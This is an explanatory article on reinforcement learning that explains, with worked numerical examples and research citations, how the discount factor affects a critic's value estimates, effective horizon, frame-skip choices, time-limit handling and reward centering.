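# How the Discount Factor Shapes Learned Value Estimates

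## What a critic's output is and where the discount enters

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function (usually a neural network) that estimates the reward still to come from the current situation as a single number. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), determines how much later rewards count toward this estimate. It is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's contribution once for each step of delay, and engineers usually set it before training starts.

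At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number that may be negative. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for its charging station. The state might include the robot's position and battery level, and the actions are moves. Reaching the charger brings a positive reward, and hitting a wall brings a negative one. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

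The return is the sum of rewards from now on, each scaled down for its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, and a reward k steps after it has weight γ^k. Some textbooks number the rewards from 1, but the weights are the same. Rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 7 with γ = 1, 6.05 with γ = 0.9, and 3.25 with γ = 0.5.

### Values and the Bellman equation

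Returns depend partly on chance, so critics estimate their average, called the expected return. Some critics estimate V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Others estimate Q(s, a), the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each one.

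Everything in the return after the first reward is itself a return, the one that starts from the next state, multiplied by one extra γ. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the policy's actions and the environment's responses. The equation looks only one step ahead. But it also holds at s′, and at the state after that, so the γs multiply up and the weight γ^k comes back.

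### One update, with numbers

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into a training rule. The agent takes one step from s to s′ and collects the reward r. The learning algorithm then compares the old estimate V(s) with a target, r + γV(s′), and moves the estimate a small fraction α of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error. Suppose the critic currently estimates a value of 5 for s and 6 for s′, the reward for the step was 1, and α is 0.1.

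| γ | Target, 1 + 6γ | TD error | New V(s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 6.94 | +1.94 | 5.194 |
| 0.9 | 6.40 | +1.40 | 5.140 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 4.900 |

The experience is the same in every row, yet in the last one the estimate goes down. (A critic that had trained at 0.5 for a while would hold different numbers than 5 and 6 to begin with, so the table isolates a single update.)

In a short corridor where the only reward is 1, for stepping onto the goal and ending the episode, repeated updates bring the value of the cell next to the goal to 1. The cell before it has no reward, so its target is γ times 1, and the cell before that ends up at γ². With γ = 0.9, the three values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Although the update rule contains no γ², it arises because each target includes another estimate, a practice called bootstrapping.

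In a neural critic, the TD error drives a small change to the network's weights rather than to a table entry. After millions of such changes, the weights fit targets that were all computed with the same γ. The trained network takes a state as input, but not γ. In Bista's example code, the environment's step function returns the next state, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode, while γ is an argument of the learning function, with a default of 0.99. Monte Carlo methods, which average complete observed returns instead of bootstrapping, also need γ to compute each return.

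### What critics are for

The most direct use of a critic's estimates is choosing actions. An agent with a Q critic can take the action with the highest estimate. An agent with a V critic also needs a model that predicts the reward r and next state s′ for each action, so that it can compare r + γV(s′) across actions. It therefore uses γ in choosing actions as well as in learning V.

In actor-critic methods, a separate network, the actor, holds the policy, and the critic is used to evaluate the actor's actions. The evaluation is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The TD error is a rough estimate of the advantage, so the step in the table above would make the action more likely at γ = 0.9 and less likely at γ = 0.5.

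Programs that plan by search also use critics. A game program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it stops at certain positions, the leaves of its search tree, and uses a value network to estimate the outcome from there.

People who study agents also read a critic's output because it summarizes what the network has learned in training about the agent's prospects. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, to train an agent at γ = 0.99 in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. Crafter gives a reward of 1 for the first completion of each of 22 achievements and plus or minus 0.1 for changes in health. They then edited single features of a state and recorded how the critic's output changed. Collecting a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of 3,483 test states the critic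 rated "diamond and pickaxe" above all three alternatives with one or both missing. This shows that it had learned the rule and was not just responding to the diamond. The same method exposed a crude shortcut in which swapping in a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in 89.1% of episode pairs, apparently because a full inventory signals that few rewards remain. Naderi and colleagues think safety audits could use the method to find such shortcuts before they consistently influence behaviour.

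The discount hardly matters to the diamond result, because every test state came from the moment just before a diamond was collected. It matters more in the test with plants, which the agent can eat only when ripe. The critic valued the ripe plant more than the unripe one in 99.31% of states, by 0.652 on average. An unripe plant may still ripen, so part of that gap presumably comes from discounting the wait. With γ = 1, there would be no gap for an agent certain to stay, survive and eventually eat the plant. We can't tell from the average gap how much is due to waiting and how much to the risk that the agent never eats the plant.

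### Three roles for one number

Engineers set γ below 1 for different reasons, which textbooks tend to list together. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes γ as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick to bound an infinite sum.

The interest-rate reading treats γ as a preference for earlier reward. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) give the economic argument in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that a reward earned sooner is worth more if it can be invested. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Without a discount, both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no incentive to take the shorter one.

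The discount factor γ can determine which policy is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a choice between three paths. The first pays 2 per step, starting two steps away; the second pays 10 per step from five steps away; the third pays 11 per step from six steps away. At γ = 0.9, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best. The third is best when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909, and the first is best when γ is below about 0.585.

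The preference can make ending an episode better than continuing it. A Crafter agent at full health with every achievement collected can earn reward only by regaining health, which it must first lose. The loss gives −0.1 and the recovery +0.1, so without a discount they cancel. At γ = 0.99, with the loss 10 steps away and the recovery 40 steps away, they sum to about −0.024, so ending the episode, which is worth 0, is better. Naderi and colleagues found that 69.0% of their evaluation episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, which carries no penalty. Discounting is probably only part of the explanation. In 99.2% of the states just before the lava, food, water or energy was at two or below, so the agent would soon have lost health anyway, and a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour with γ unchanged.

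Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established that a fixed discount is suitable for general use, for instance as a model of what humans want.

As a mathematical device, γ does two things. If a task never ends and pays 1 per step, the plain sum of rewards is infinite; with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the sum is finite. The second benefit concerns convergence. Take any two guesses about the values, U and V, and apply the Bellman update T to every state in both. The rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves only γ times the average disagreement at the next states. Hence

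max |TU − TV| ≤ γ · max |U − V|

Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so repeating it makes any starting guess converge to them. An initial error of 10 is sure to fall below 1 within 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, and within 230 at γ = 0.99. Zhao (2025) notes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the values are also well defined at γ = 1 if the policy reaches an end from every state. The convergence proof covers only exact updates, and neural critics can fail to converge whatever the value of γ.

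That fragility is one reason why γ became a tuning parameter. Zhao writes that the discount should ideally come from the task, but that with neural networks a lower γ generally gives much more stable performance even when the objective contains no discount. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) describes the same mismatch as a gap between a discounted objective in theory and an undiscounted one in practice. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik and colleagues object to treating γ as just another setting. They argue that for algorithms that act greedily on their value estimates, changing γ changes the problem being solved. With the three paths, for example, an engineer who lowers γ from 0.95 to 0.9 to stabilize training also changes the best choice from the third path to the second, perhaps unintentionally.

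### The discount as a chance of survival

Discounting by γ is exactly equivalent to counting every reward in full in a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. A reward k steps away arrives only if the process continues k times in a row, which has probability γ^k, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies five steps away contributes 5.9, whether it is certain to arrive and discounted to 59% of its value or has a 59% chance of arriving and counts in full.

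Boutilier and colleagues suggest a robot that can break down as a natural case. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) goes further and rejects the explanation that γ is there to keep the sum bounded, because it gives no insight into what γ means, whereas a lifetime gives engineers a way to choose γ. Its example is a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, and solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998. Murphy calculates that a much lower γ of 0.95, with steps of a tenth of a second, corresponds to a life of about two seconds, or 20 steps. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for the same γ. The two figures agree because the second leaves out the first period, which is certain.

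The equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. Real dangers are seldom like that. The chance may also be unknown, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that the weights can then follow a hyperbolic curve instead of an exponential one. Real dangers also affect the critic through its training data. Crafter's zombies, for example, can kill the agent whatever γ is, and the data reflect those deaths. Discounting by γ then acts as an additional chance of stopping. If the environment ends the episode with probability 1% per step and γ is 0.99, a reward k steps away gets an expected weight of 0.9801^k, the same as in a perfectly safe environment with γ = 0.9801.

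### Four ingredients in one output

A critic's output of 0.5 could mean a reward of 0.5 on the next step, an even chance of a reward of 1 on the next step, or, if γ is 0.99, a certain reward of 1 that is 69 steps away. The output depends on the rewards, the environment's dynamics, the agent's policy and the discount, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

A long enough log of the agent's states, actions and rewards allows good estimates of the first three. The rewards are usually an engineer's choice, as Bista stresses, and so is the discount, but only the rewards appear in the log. Textbooks disagree on whether the discount is part of the problem. Bista includes γ in the formal definition of the decision process, along with the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, while Zhao leaves it out and lists the distribution of starting states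 instead. If two engineers trained critics on the same log, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.99, the critics could correctly give values of 0.35 and 0.90 for the same state, ten steps before a guaranteed reward of 1.

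## How the discount decides which future rewards count

A reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value at γ = 0.9, 61% at γ = 0.99 and 95% at γ = 0.999. The discount therefore determines how far ahead rewards still noticeably affect a critic's estimate. Engineers usually approximate this distance, in steps, with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

### Horizon, half-life and share

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step, forever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and everything after the first term equals γS. So S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. The same formula gives the agent's mean lifetime in steps if γ is read as its chance of surviving each step, because the lifetime then follows a geometric distribution, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*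 (2021) notes.

Rewards just beyond the effective horizon still count towards the value estimate. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) write in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning Over Multiple Horizons* that the agent neglects rewards *far* beyond the horizon, and the discount weights determine how far. The weights from step k onwards add up to γ^k/(1−γ), a formula that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists for this kind of discounting. Dividing by the total weight, 1/(1−γ), leaves γ^k, so the first k rewards of a steady stream contribute a share of 1−γ^k of its value. If k is the effective horizon, that share is 65% at γ = 0.9 and about 63% for γ close to 1, so more than a third of the value comes from beyond the horizon. It takes about three horizons to reach 95%.

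The half-life is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight. Solving γ^h = 0.5 gives h = ln 0.5/ln γ, or roughly 0.69 horizons when γ is close to 1. In a steady stream of rewards, those that arrive before the half-life make up half the total discounted value.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Share within 10 steps | Share within 100 steps | Share within 1,000 steps |
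| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 230.7 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than 1% but makes the horizon ten times longer. It also makes the steady stream worth ten times as much, so the critic's outputs grow. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices on simulated robots, found that performance depended heavily on γ. It recommends starting at 0.99 and tuning for each environment. Some algorithms also change γ during training.

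### Two states whose ranking depends on γ

Suppose state X leads to a reward of 1 after 5 steps and state Y leads to a reward of 10 after 200 steps, with no other rewards in either case. Their values are γ^5 and 10γ^200.

| γ | Value of X | Value of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| 0.997 | 0.985 | 5.48 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 8.19 |

The two are equal when γ^5 = 10γ^200, or γ^195 = 0.1, which gives γ = 0.1^(1/195) ≈ 0.988. This value depends only on the ratio of the rewards and the extra delay. At this γ, the effective horizon is about 85 steps. Y's reward is more than two horizons away, but it is large enough to make up for its small weight.

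Two accurate critics, one trained at γ = 0.98 and the other at γ = 0.99, should therefore rank X and Y in opposite orders. So even the ranking of states depends on the discount factor as well as the environment.

Some rankings hold at every discount. If one state's cumulative reward is at least as high as another's at every time step, its value is at least as high for any γ. X and Y don't meet this condition, because X's cumulative reward is higher from step 5 to step 199 and Y's is higher from step 200. With critics at several discounts, an observer could see the ranking flip and infer that Y's reward is larger but later. A single critic shows the ranking at only one discount.

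### From steps to seconds

The horizon is measured in decisions, and the engineer also chooses how much time each decision covers. Atari games, a standard test for these agents, run at 60 frames a second. Agents usually repeat each action for several frames, and the number of frames is called the frame skip. According to *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), an agent with the standard skip of 4 makes a decision every fifteenth of a second. At γ = 0.99, its horizon of 100 decisions is under 7 seconds of play.

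Other skips are common. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, had agents act every 5 frames, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) kept that skip with γ = 0.99. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), two separate skip settings of 4 multiplied to give 16 frames per decision. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) report that on many Atari games agents learn better policies with some skipping, even with skips as high as 180. The table gives each skip's horizon at γ = 0.99 and the γ that would keep the discounting per second the same as at a skip of 4.

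| Frames per decision | Decisions per second | Horizon at γ = 0.99 | γ for equal discounting per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 1.7 s | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7 s | 0.99 |
| 5 | 12 | 8.3 s | 0.9875 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 26.7 s | 0.961 |
| 180 | 0.33 | 300 s | 0.636 |

Changing the frame skip can reverse the critic's ranking. At 15 decisions a second, the reward after Y is 13.3 seconds away, and at γ = 0.99 the critic should prefer Y. If the engineer switches to 60 decisions a second and leaves γ alone, the same 13.3 seconds take 800 steps. Y is then worth 0.003, while X, whose reward is now 20 steps away, is worth 0.82.

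Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues attribute the benefit of frame skipping to the task requiring fewer decisions, which can make up for the coarser control. But at a fixed γ, changing the frame skip also changes the horizon in seconds, and the results alone can't separate the two effects.

If the discount per step is fixed, the horizon in seconds shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give the standard correction in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. The discount per step should be γ^δt, where γ is the discount per second and δt is the length of a step in seconds. *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021) applies the same idea by setting the discount per environment step to 0.99^(1/4), so that four steps together discount by 0.99. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) trained agents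 on a pendulum with steps of 50, 10 and 2 milliseconds and discounts of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996 respectively, which all give a horizon of 5 seconds.

A sensible horizon can be less than a millisecond of physical time. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control fuel injection in a simulated engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring. They fixed the horizon T at 10 simulation time units, about half a millisecond in a laboratory engine, to cover the time the chamber takes to refuel. They then set γ = 1 − Δt/T for each decision interval Δt, and training went better than with one γ for all intervals.

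This formula keeps the nominal horizon, 1/(1−γ), constant in physical time, but the weight on a reward at a given delay still depends on the decision interval. The decision intervals ranged from 0.25 to 8 time units, which gives discounts from 0.975 down to 0.2. With a nominal horizon of 10 time units, a reward 8 time units away has a weight of 0.44 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. The power rule of Tallec and colleagues would make these weights equal. The two rules nearly agree when the decision interval is short compared with the horizon.

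Short steps cause problems under either rule. More decisions fit into the same horizon, which makes it harder to tell which of them earned a reward, as Holme and colleagues point out. Tallec and colleagues also prove that the Q values of all actions in a state converge to the same number as steps shrink, even with a corrected γ, because an action that lasts an instant hardly affects the return.

### When a time limit looks like an ending

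Training episodes usually have a time limit. Often the limit isn't part of the task, and engineers impose it so that the agent restarts from varied situations. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes termination, an ending that belongs to the task, such as a crash or a win, from truncation, an arbitrary cut-off. No reward follows a termination, so the TD target for the last step is r. After a truncation, the agent could have kept collecting reward, so the target should be r + γV(s′), as on any other step.

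Code that uses the reward alone as the target at both true endings and time limits trains the critic as if no reward could follow a time limit. For the agent that earns 1 per step forever, the true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If its episodes stop after 200 steps and its observations are the same throughout, one step in 200 has a target of 1 and the rest have 1 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, or about 67. The time limit acts as an extra 0.5% chance of stopping at each step. At γ = 0.999, the estimate is about 167 instead of 1,000, so a tenfold increase in the intended horizon makes the actual one only about 2.5 times as long.

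Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this error depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps sees a 1/T chance of the episode ending there, while one that always leaves at once sees none.

A gridworld experiment by Pardo and colleagues shows how the discount affects an agent's choices. One goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20, each move gave −1, and episodes were cut off after three steps. With γ = 0.99 and cut-offs treated as endings, only two-thirds of the updates for cells not next to a goal included the next cell's value. This made the effective discount for those cells 0.66, a horizon of about three steps, and the agent always headed for the nearest goal. When the updates also bootstrapped from the next cell's value at cut-offs, the agent headed for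 the goal worth 50.

The same correction worked on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Short episodes do not by themselves impose a short horizon, because bootstrapping passes on value from states the agent reached in other episodes.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. The agent then needs to observe the remaining time, since the same position is worth less with 10 steps left than with 500. In a version of Hopper limited to 300 steps, an agent that observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end. On a pendulum-balancing task with a 1,000-step limit, a critic that observed it learned that the expected return falls as time runs out, while the standard critic learned a constant estimate.

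Studies disagree about how much the error matters in practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the limit. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* found no effect and suggests that its 1,000-step limits were long enough for the error not to matter. That fits the arithmetic above, where a 1,000-step limit reduces a horizon of 100 only to 91, although at γ = 0.999 the same limit treated as an ending would halve the horizon. But *Learning to Locomote* also used environments with a default limit of 1,000 steps, so the length of the limit can't fully explain the different results. The studies also trained different kinds of critic, which may explain the rest.

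Gymnasium reports termination and truncation separately, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) also report them separately. Jaxnasium's environments restart automatically, so it stores the last observation of the finished episode, which the algorithm needs to compute V(s′).

### Another quantity with the same name

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" for something else: roughly how far ahead an agent must plan to find the best action. They define it through a simple algorithm for deterministic environments. At each step the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average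 return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, the whole procedure costs T²A^k·m steps of experience, which equals T²A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest achievable exponent:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

where m_k is the number of repetitions needed to find an optimal policy at least half the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues use γ = 1 throughout, so their discount horizon is infinite, while H is finite and often small. When every correct action earns a reward but all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode, H stays small, because random continuations are enough to tell which first action leads to more reward. A discounted critic would need a discount horizon about as long as the episode to register the same rewards. When only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as long as the episode.

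H depends on both the number of steps to look ahead and the number of random continuations to sample per action. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway. Of that bound, 1 comes from looking a single action ahead, and the remaining 9.2 represents up to about 25,000 random continuations per action.

H predicts how hard an environment is to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO on 155 deterministic environments, and it found an optimal policy in 95. Among those 95, the bound based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much experience PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier bound. However, computing H requires a complete table of the environment's states, and H doesn't account for a network's ability to generalize between similar states. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance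 in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), extends the definition to environments with randomness.

The choice between X and Y shows how the two meanings differ. If each state leads to its reward whatever the agent does next, trying each option once is enough to compare them, so H is 1 at every γ. The discount horizon still determines which option has the higher discounted value. At γ = 0.9, even an agent that plans all 200 steps ahead and predicts both rewards perfectly will choose X.

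## How the discount sets the size of the number

If no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value, no return can be larger than Rmax/(1−γ). The reward k steps away contributes at most γ^k · Rmax, and the weights γ^k add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. An agent that earns Rmax on every step forever has a return of exactly Rmax/(1−γ).

With rewards of at most 1, the limit rises from 100 at γ = 0.99 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An engineer who retrains a critic with the higher discount factor may therefore see its outputs grow tenfold, even though the agent's situation is the same. The value of a steady stream of rewards grows that much, but the value of a single reward five steps away, like the one after state X, grows by less than 5%.

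The limit also determines how far wrong a critic can be when someone uses it at a different discount. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* gives a series of corrections that turn values at a discount γ into values at a higher discount γ′. After K corrections, the error is at most

((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^(K+1) · Rmax/(1 − γ′)

When the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and rewards are at most 1, the maximum possible value rises from 100 to 1,000, so the uncorrected error can be as large as 900. Each correction lowers this bound by only 10%, so it takes 21 corrections to bring the bound below 100.

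### The average reward inside every value

Some tasks, such as managing a queue of jobs, go on indefinitely. Researchers call them continuing tasks. If the policy ends up circulating among the same states wherever it starts, its average reward r̄ (the long-run reward per step) doesn't depend on the starting state. Each reward can then be split into r̄ and a deviation from r̄. The r̄ parts add up to r̄/(1−γ), which gives

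V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + d(s) + e(s)

Here d(s) is the differential value, the total extra reward the agent can expect from starting in s instead of in an average state. The last term, e(s), is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The formula goes back to David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* traces it to Theorem 4a, which Blackwell used to find policies that stay optimal at every discount close enough to 1. In the summary reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, he treats the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones, an approach that "seems rather simpler" than the existing one. In 1969, Veinott used the full version, which writes e(s) as an infinite series in powers of (1−γ)/γ. This is a Laurent series, a power series that may include negative powers, and its negative power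 produces the large constant r̄/(1−γ).

An example environment has two states, one with a reward of 2 per step and the other with a reward of 0. The agent switches states with probability 1/4 on each step, so the average reward is 1. For an agent in the state with reward 2, the expected reward is 1 above average now, 1/2 above on the next step, 1/4 above on the one after, and so on. These differences add up to a differential value of 2, and the other state's differential value is −2. The last column of the table shows how large an error, in opposite directions for the two states, would make the critic's estimates equal.

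| γ | Constant r̄/(1−γ) | Value of paying state | Value of other state | Error that makes them equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.82 | 8.18 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.98 | 98.02 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,002.00 | 998.00 | 0.2% |

At γ = 0.99, only about 2% of each value estimate differs between the two states. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also gives an example with an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, in which every state's value contains the same constant of 100. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, but a neural critic has to reproduce it separately for every state, and small errors in it can hide the differences that matter for choosing actions.

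### Subtracting the average reward

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose learning the constant once for all states. The algorithm keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average reward and subtracts it from every reward, so that the TD error becomes

r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

If R̄ is accurate, the critic learns only d(s) + e(s). In one of the paper's examples, three states form a loop, and one of the three moves gives a reward of 3 while the others give 0. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and the centered values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. At γ = 0.9, the centered values are almost the same, at 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04.

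Naik and colleagues argue that centering is useful even though a neural network already has bias weights, which add a constant to its output. They say a bias weight generally doesn't settle at r̄/(1−γ), and that it learns more slowly because its updates interact with those of all the other weights. There is some evidence against this view for critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) argue that with a suitably scaled constant feature, discounted TD learning behaves much like a method that subtracts the average reward, even early in training.

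The simplest way to estimate R̄ is a moving average of the rewards received. Naik and colleagues tested it on a row of seven states with an average reward of 0.25. Without centering, the critic started with an error of roughly 0.25/(1−γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99, and took much longer to reduce it than the critic with simple centering. It eventually reached a slightly lower error than the centered critic, whose estimate of R̄ kept fluctuating.

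A moving average can fail in off-policy learning, where the agent learns about one policy while acting on another. In one test, the policy that collected the data moved right 70% of the time and earned about 0.5 per step, while the policy under evaluation earned 0.25. The moving average tracks the reward of the first policy, so R̄ is about 0.25 too high. An error of k in R̄ shifts every value by k/(1−γ), which here is about 25 at γ = 0.99. That is as large as the offset that centering was supposed to remove, but with the opposite sign. Naik and colleagues therefore also propose value-based centering, which adjusts R̄ using the TD error. In this test, it brought R̄ much closer to 0.25.

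They then tested value-based centering with Q-learning, which learns the Q values of the best policy, on a queueing task. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the size of the learned values in states the agent visited late in training. The last column, which is not from the paper, multiplies the uncentered values by 1−γ to give a rough reward per step.

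| γ | Without centering | With centering | Without centering, times (1−γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 0.17 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 | 2.66 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 | 2.68 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 | 1.43 |

The uncentered values grow tenfold when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, as the formula predicts. At 0.999 they should be near 2,700 but reach only about half that. The critic's estimates were probably still rising towards the constant when training ended, although a worse policy would also lower them.

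Without centering, the agent performed worse as γ approached 1. The centered agent did at least as well at every γ, and it kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings. On two control tasks, moving a puck and balancing a pendulum, the uncentered agent's performance rose with γ and then fell, while the centered agent's performance didn't fall at high γ. In a simple fruit-catching game, however, one version of the uncentered agent did well even at high γ.

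Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested value-based centering on larger problems, using simulated robots and four common actor-critic algorithms: DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. They measured performance as reward per step above that of random actions, so a 100% loss means the agent did no better than random. On a walking humanoid that the simulator reset whenever it was about to fall, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the algorithms' performance by 42% to 75% without centering and by 3% to 13% with it.

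Centering helped less on some robots that were never reset. On a four-legged robot, TD3 lost 60% at the higher discount without centering and 66% with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that none of the algorithms could solve these tasks even at 0.99, and that a longer horizon makes them harder. If so, a high discount causes two problems, large values and harder prediction, and centering removes only the first.

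It is also unclear which estimate of R̄ works best with neural networks. Wan and colleagues found value-based centering the most effective, but the moving average worked surprisingly well even for off-policy algorithms. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the moving average with SAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that value-based centering can become unstable with deep networks, depending on how the algorithm computes the TD error that updates R̄.

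### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises every value by c/(1−γ). This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can still impair learning. Naik and colleagues added constants from −8 to 8 to the rewards in the queueing task. At γ = 0.99, adding 8 raises every value by 800, about three times the original values. The uncentered agent learned very differently in each version, while the centered agent was unaffected because subtracting R̄ removed the constant. On Wan and colleagues' humanoid, adding 100 to every reward made three of the four uncentered algorithms do worse than random actions. With centering, no algorithm lost more than 8%.

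If the episode ends after T more steps, the constant arrives only T times and adds

c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ)

The table shows this amount for c = 1.

| Steps left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 632.3 | 1,000 |
| No end | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

The critic's estimate therefore partly reflects how much time is left. At γ = 0.99, the added amount falls from 63.4 to 9.6 between 100 and 10 steps before the end, even if nothing else about the agent's prospects has changed. The critic can learn this pattern only if the state carries some information about the time left. The discount determines when the amount starts to fall noticeably. At γ = 0.9, it barely changes until the last few dozen steps, whereas at γ = 1 it falls by the same amount on every step.

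When the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the constant also changes which policy is best. A positive constant favors longer episodes, and a negative one favors shorter episodes. In Crafter, where each achievement gives a reward of 1, a bonus of 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 would add almost 1 to the discounted return of an agent that survives for many more steps, and almost nothing to that of an agent about to die.

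Centering is a constant shift, so it can cause the same problem. Naik and colleagues give the example of a gridworld where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward 0, and the agent no longer has an incentive to reach the goal.

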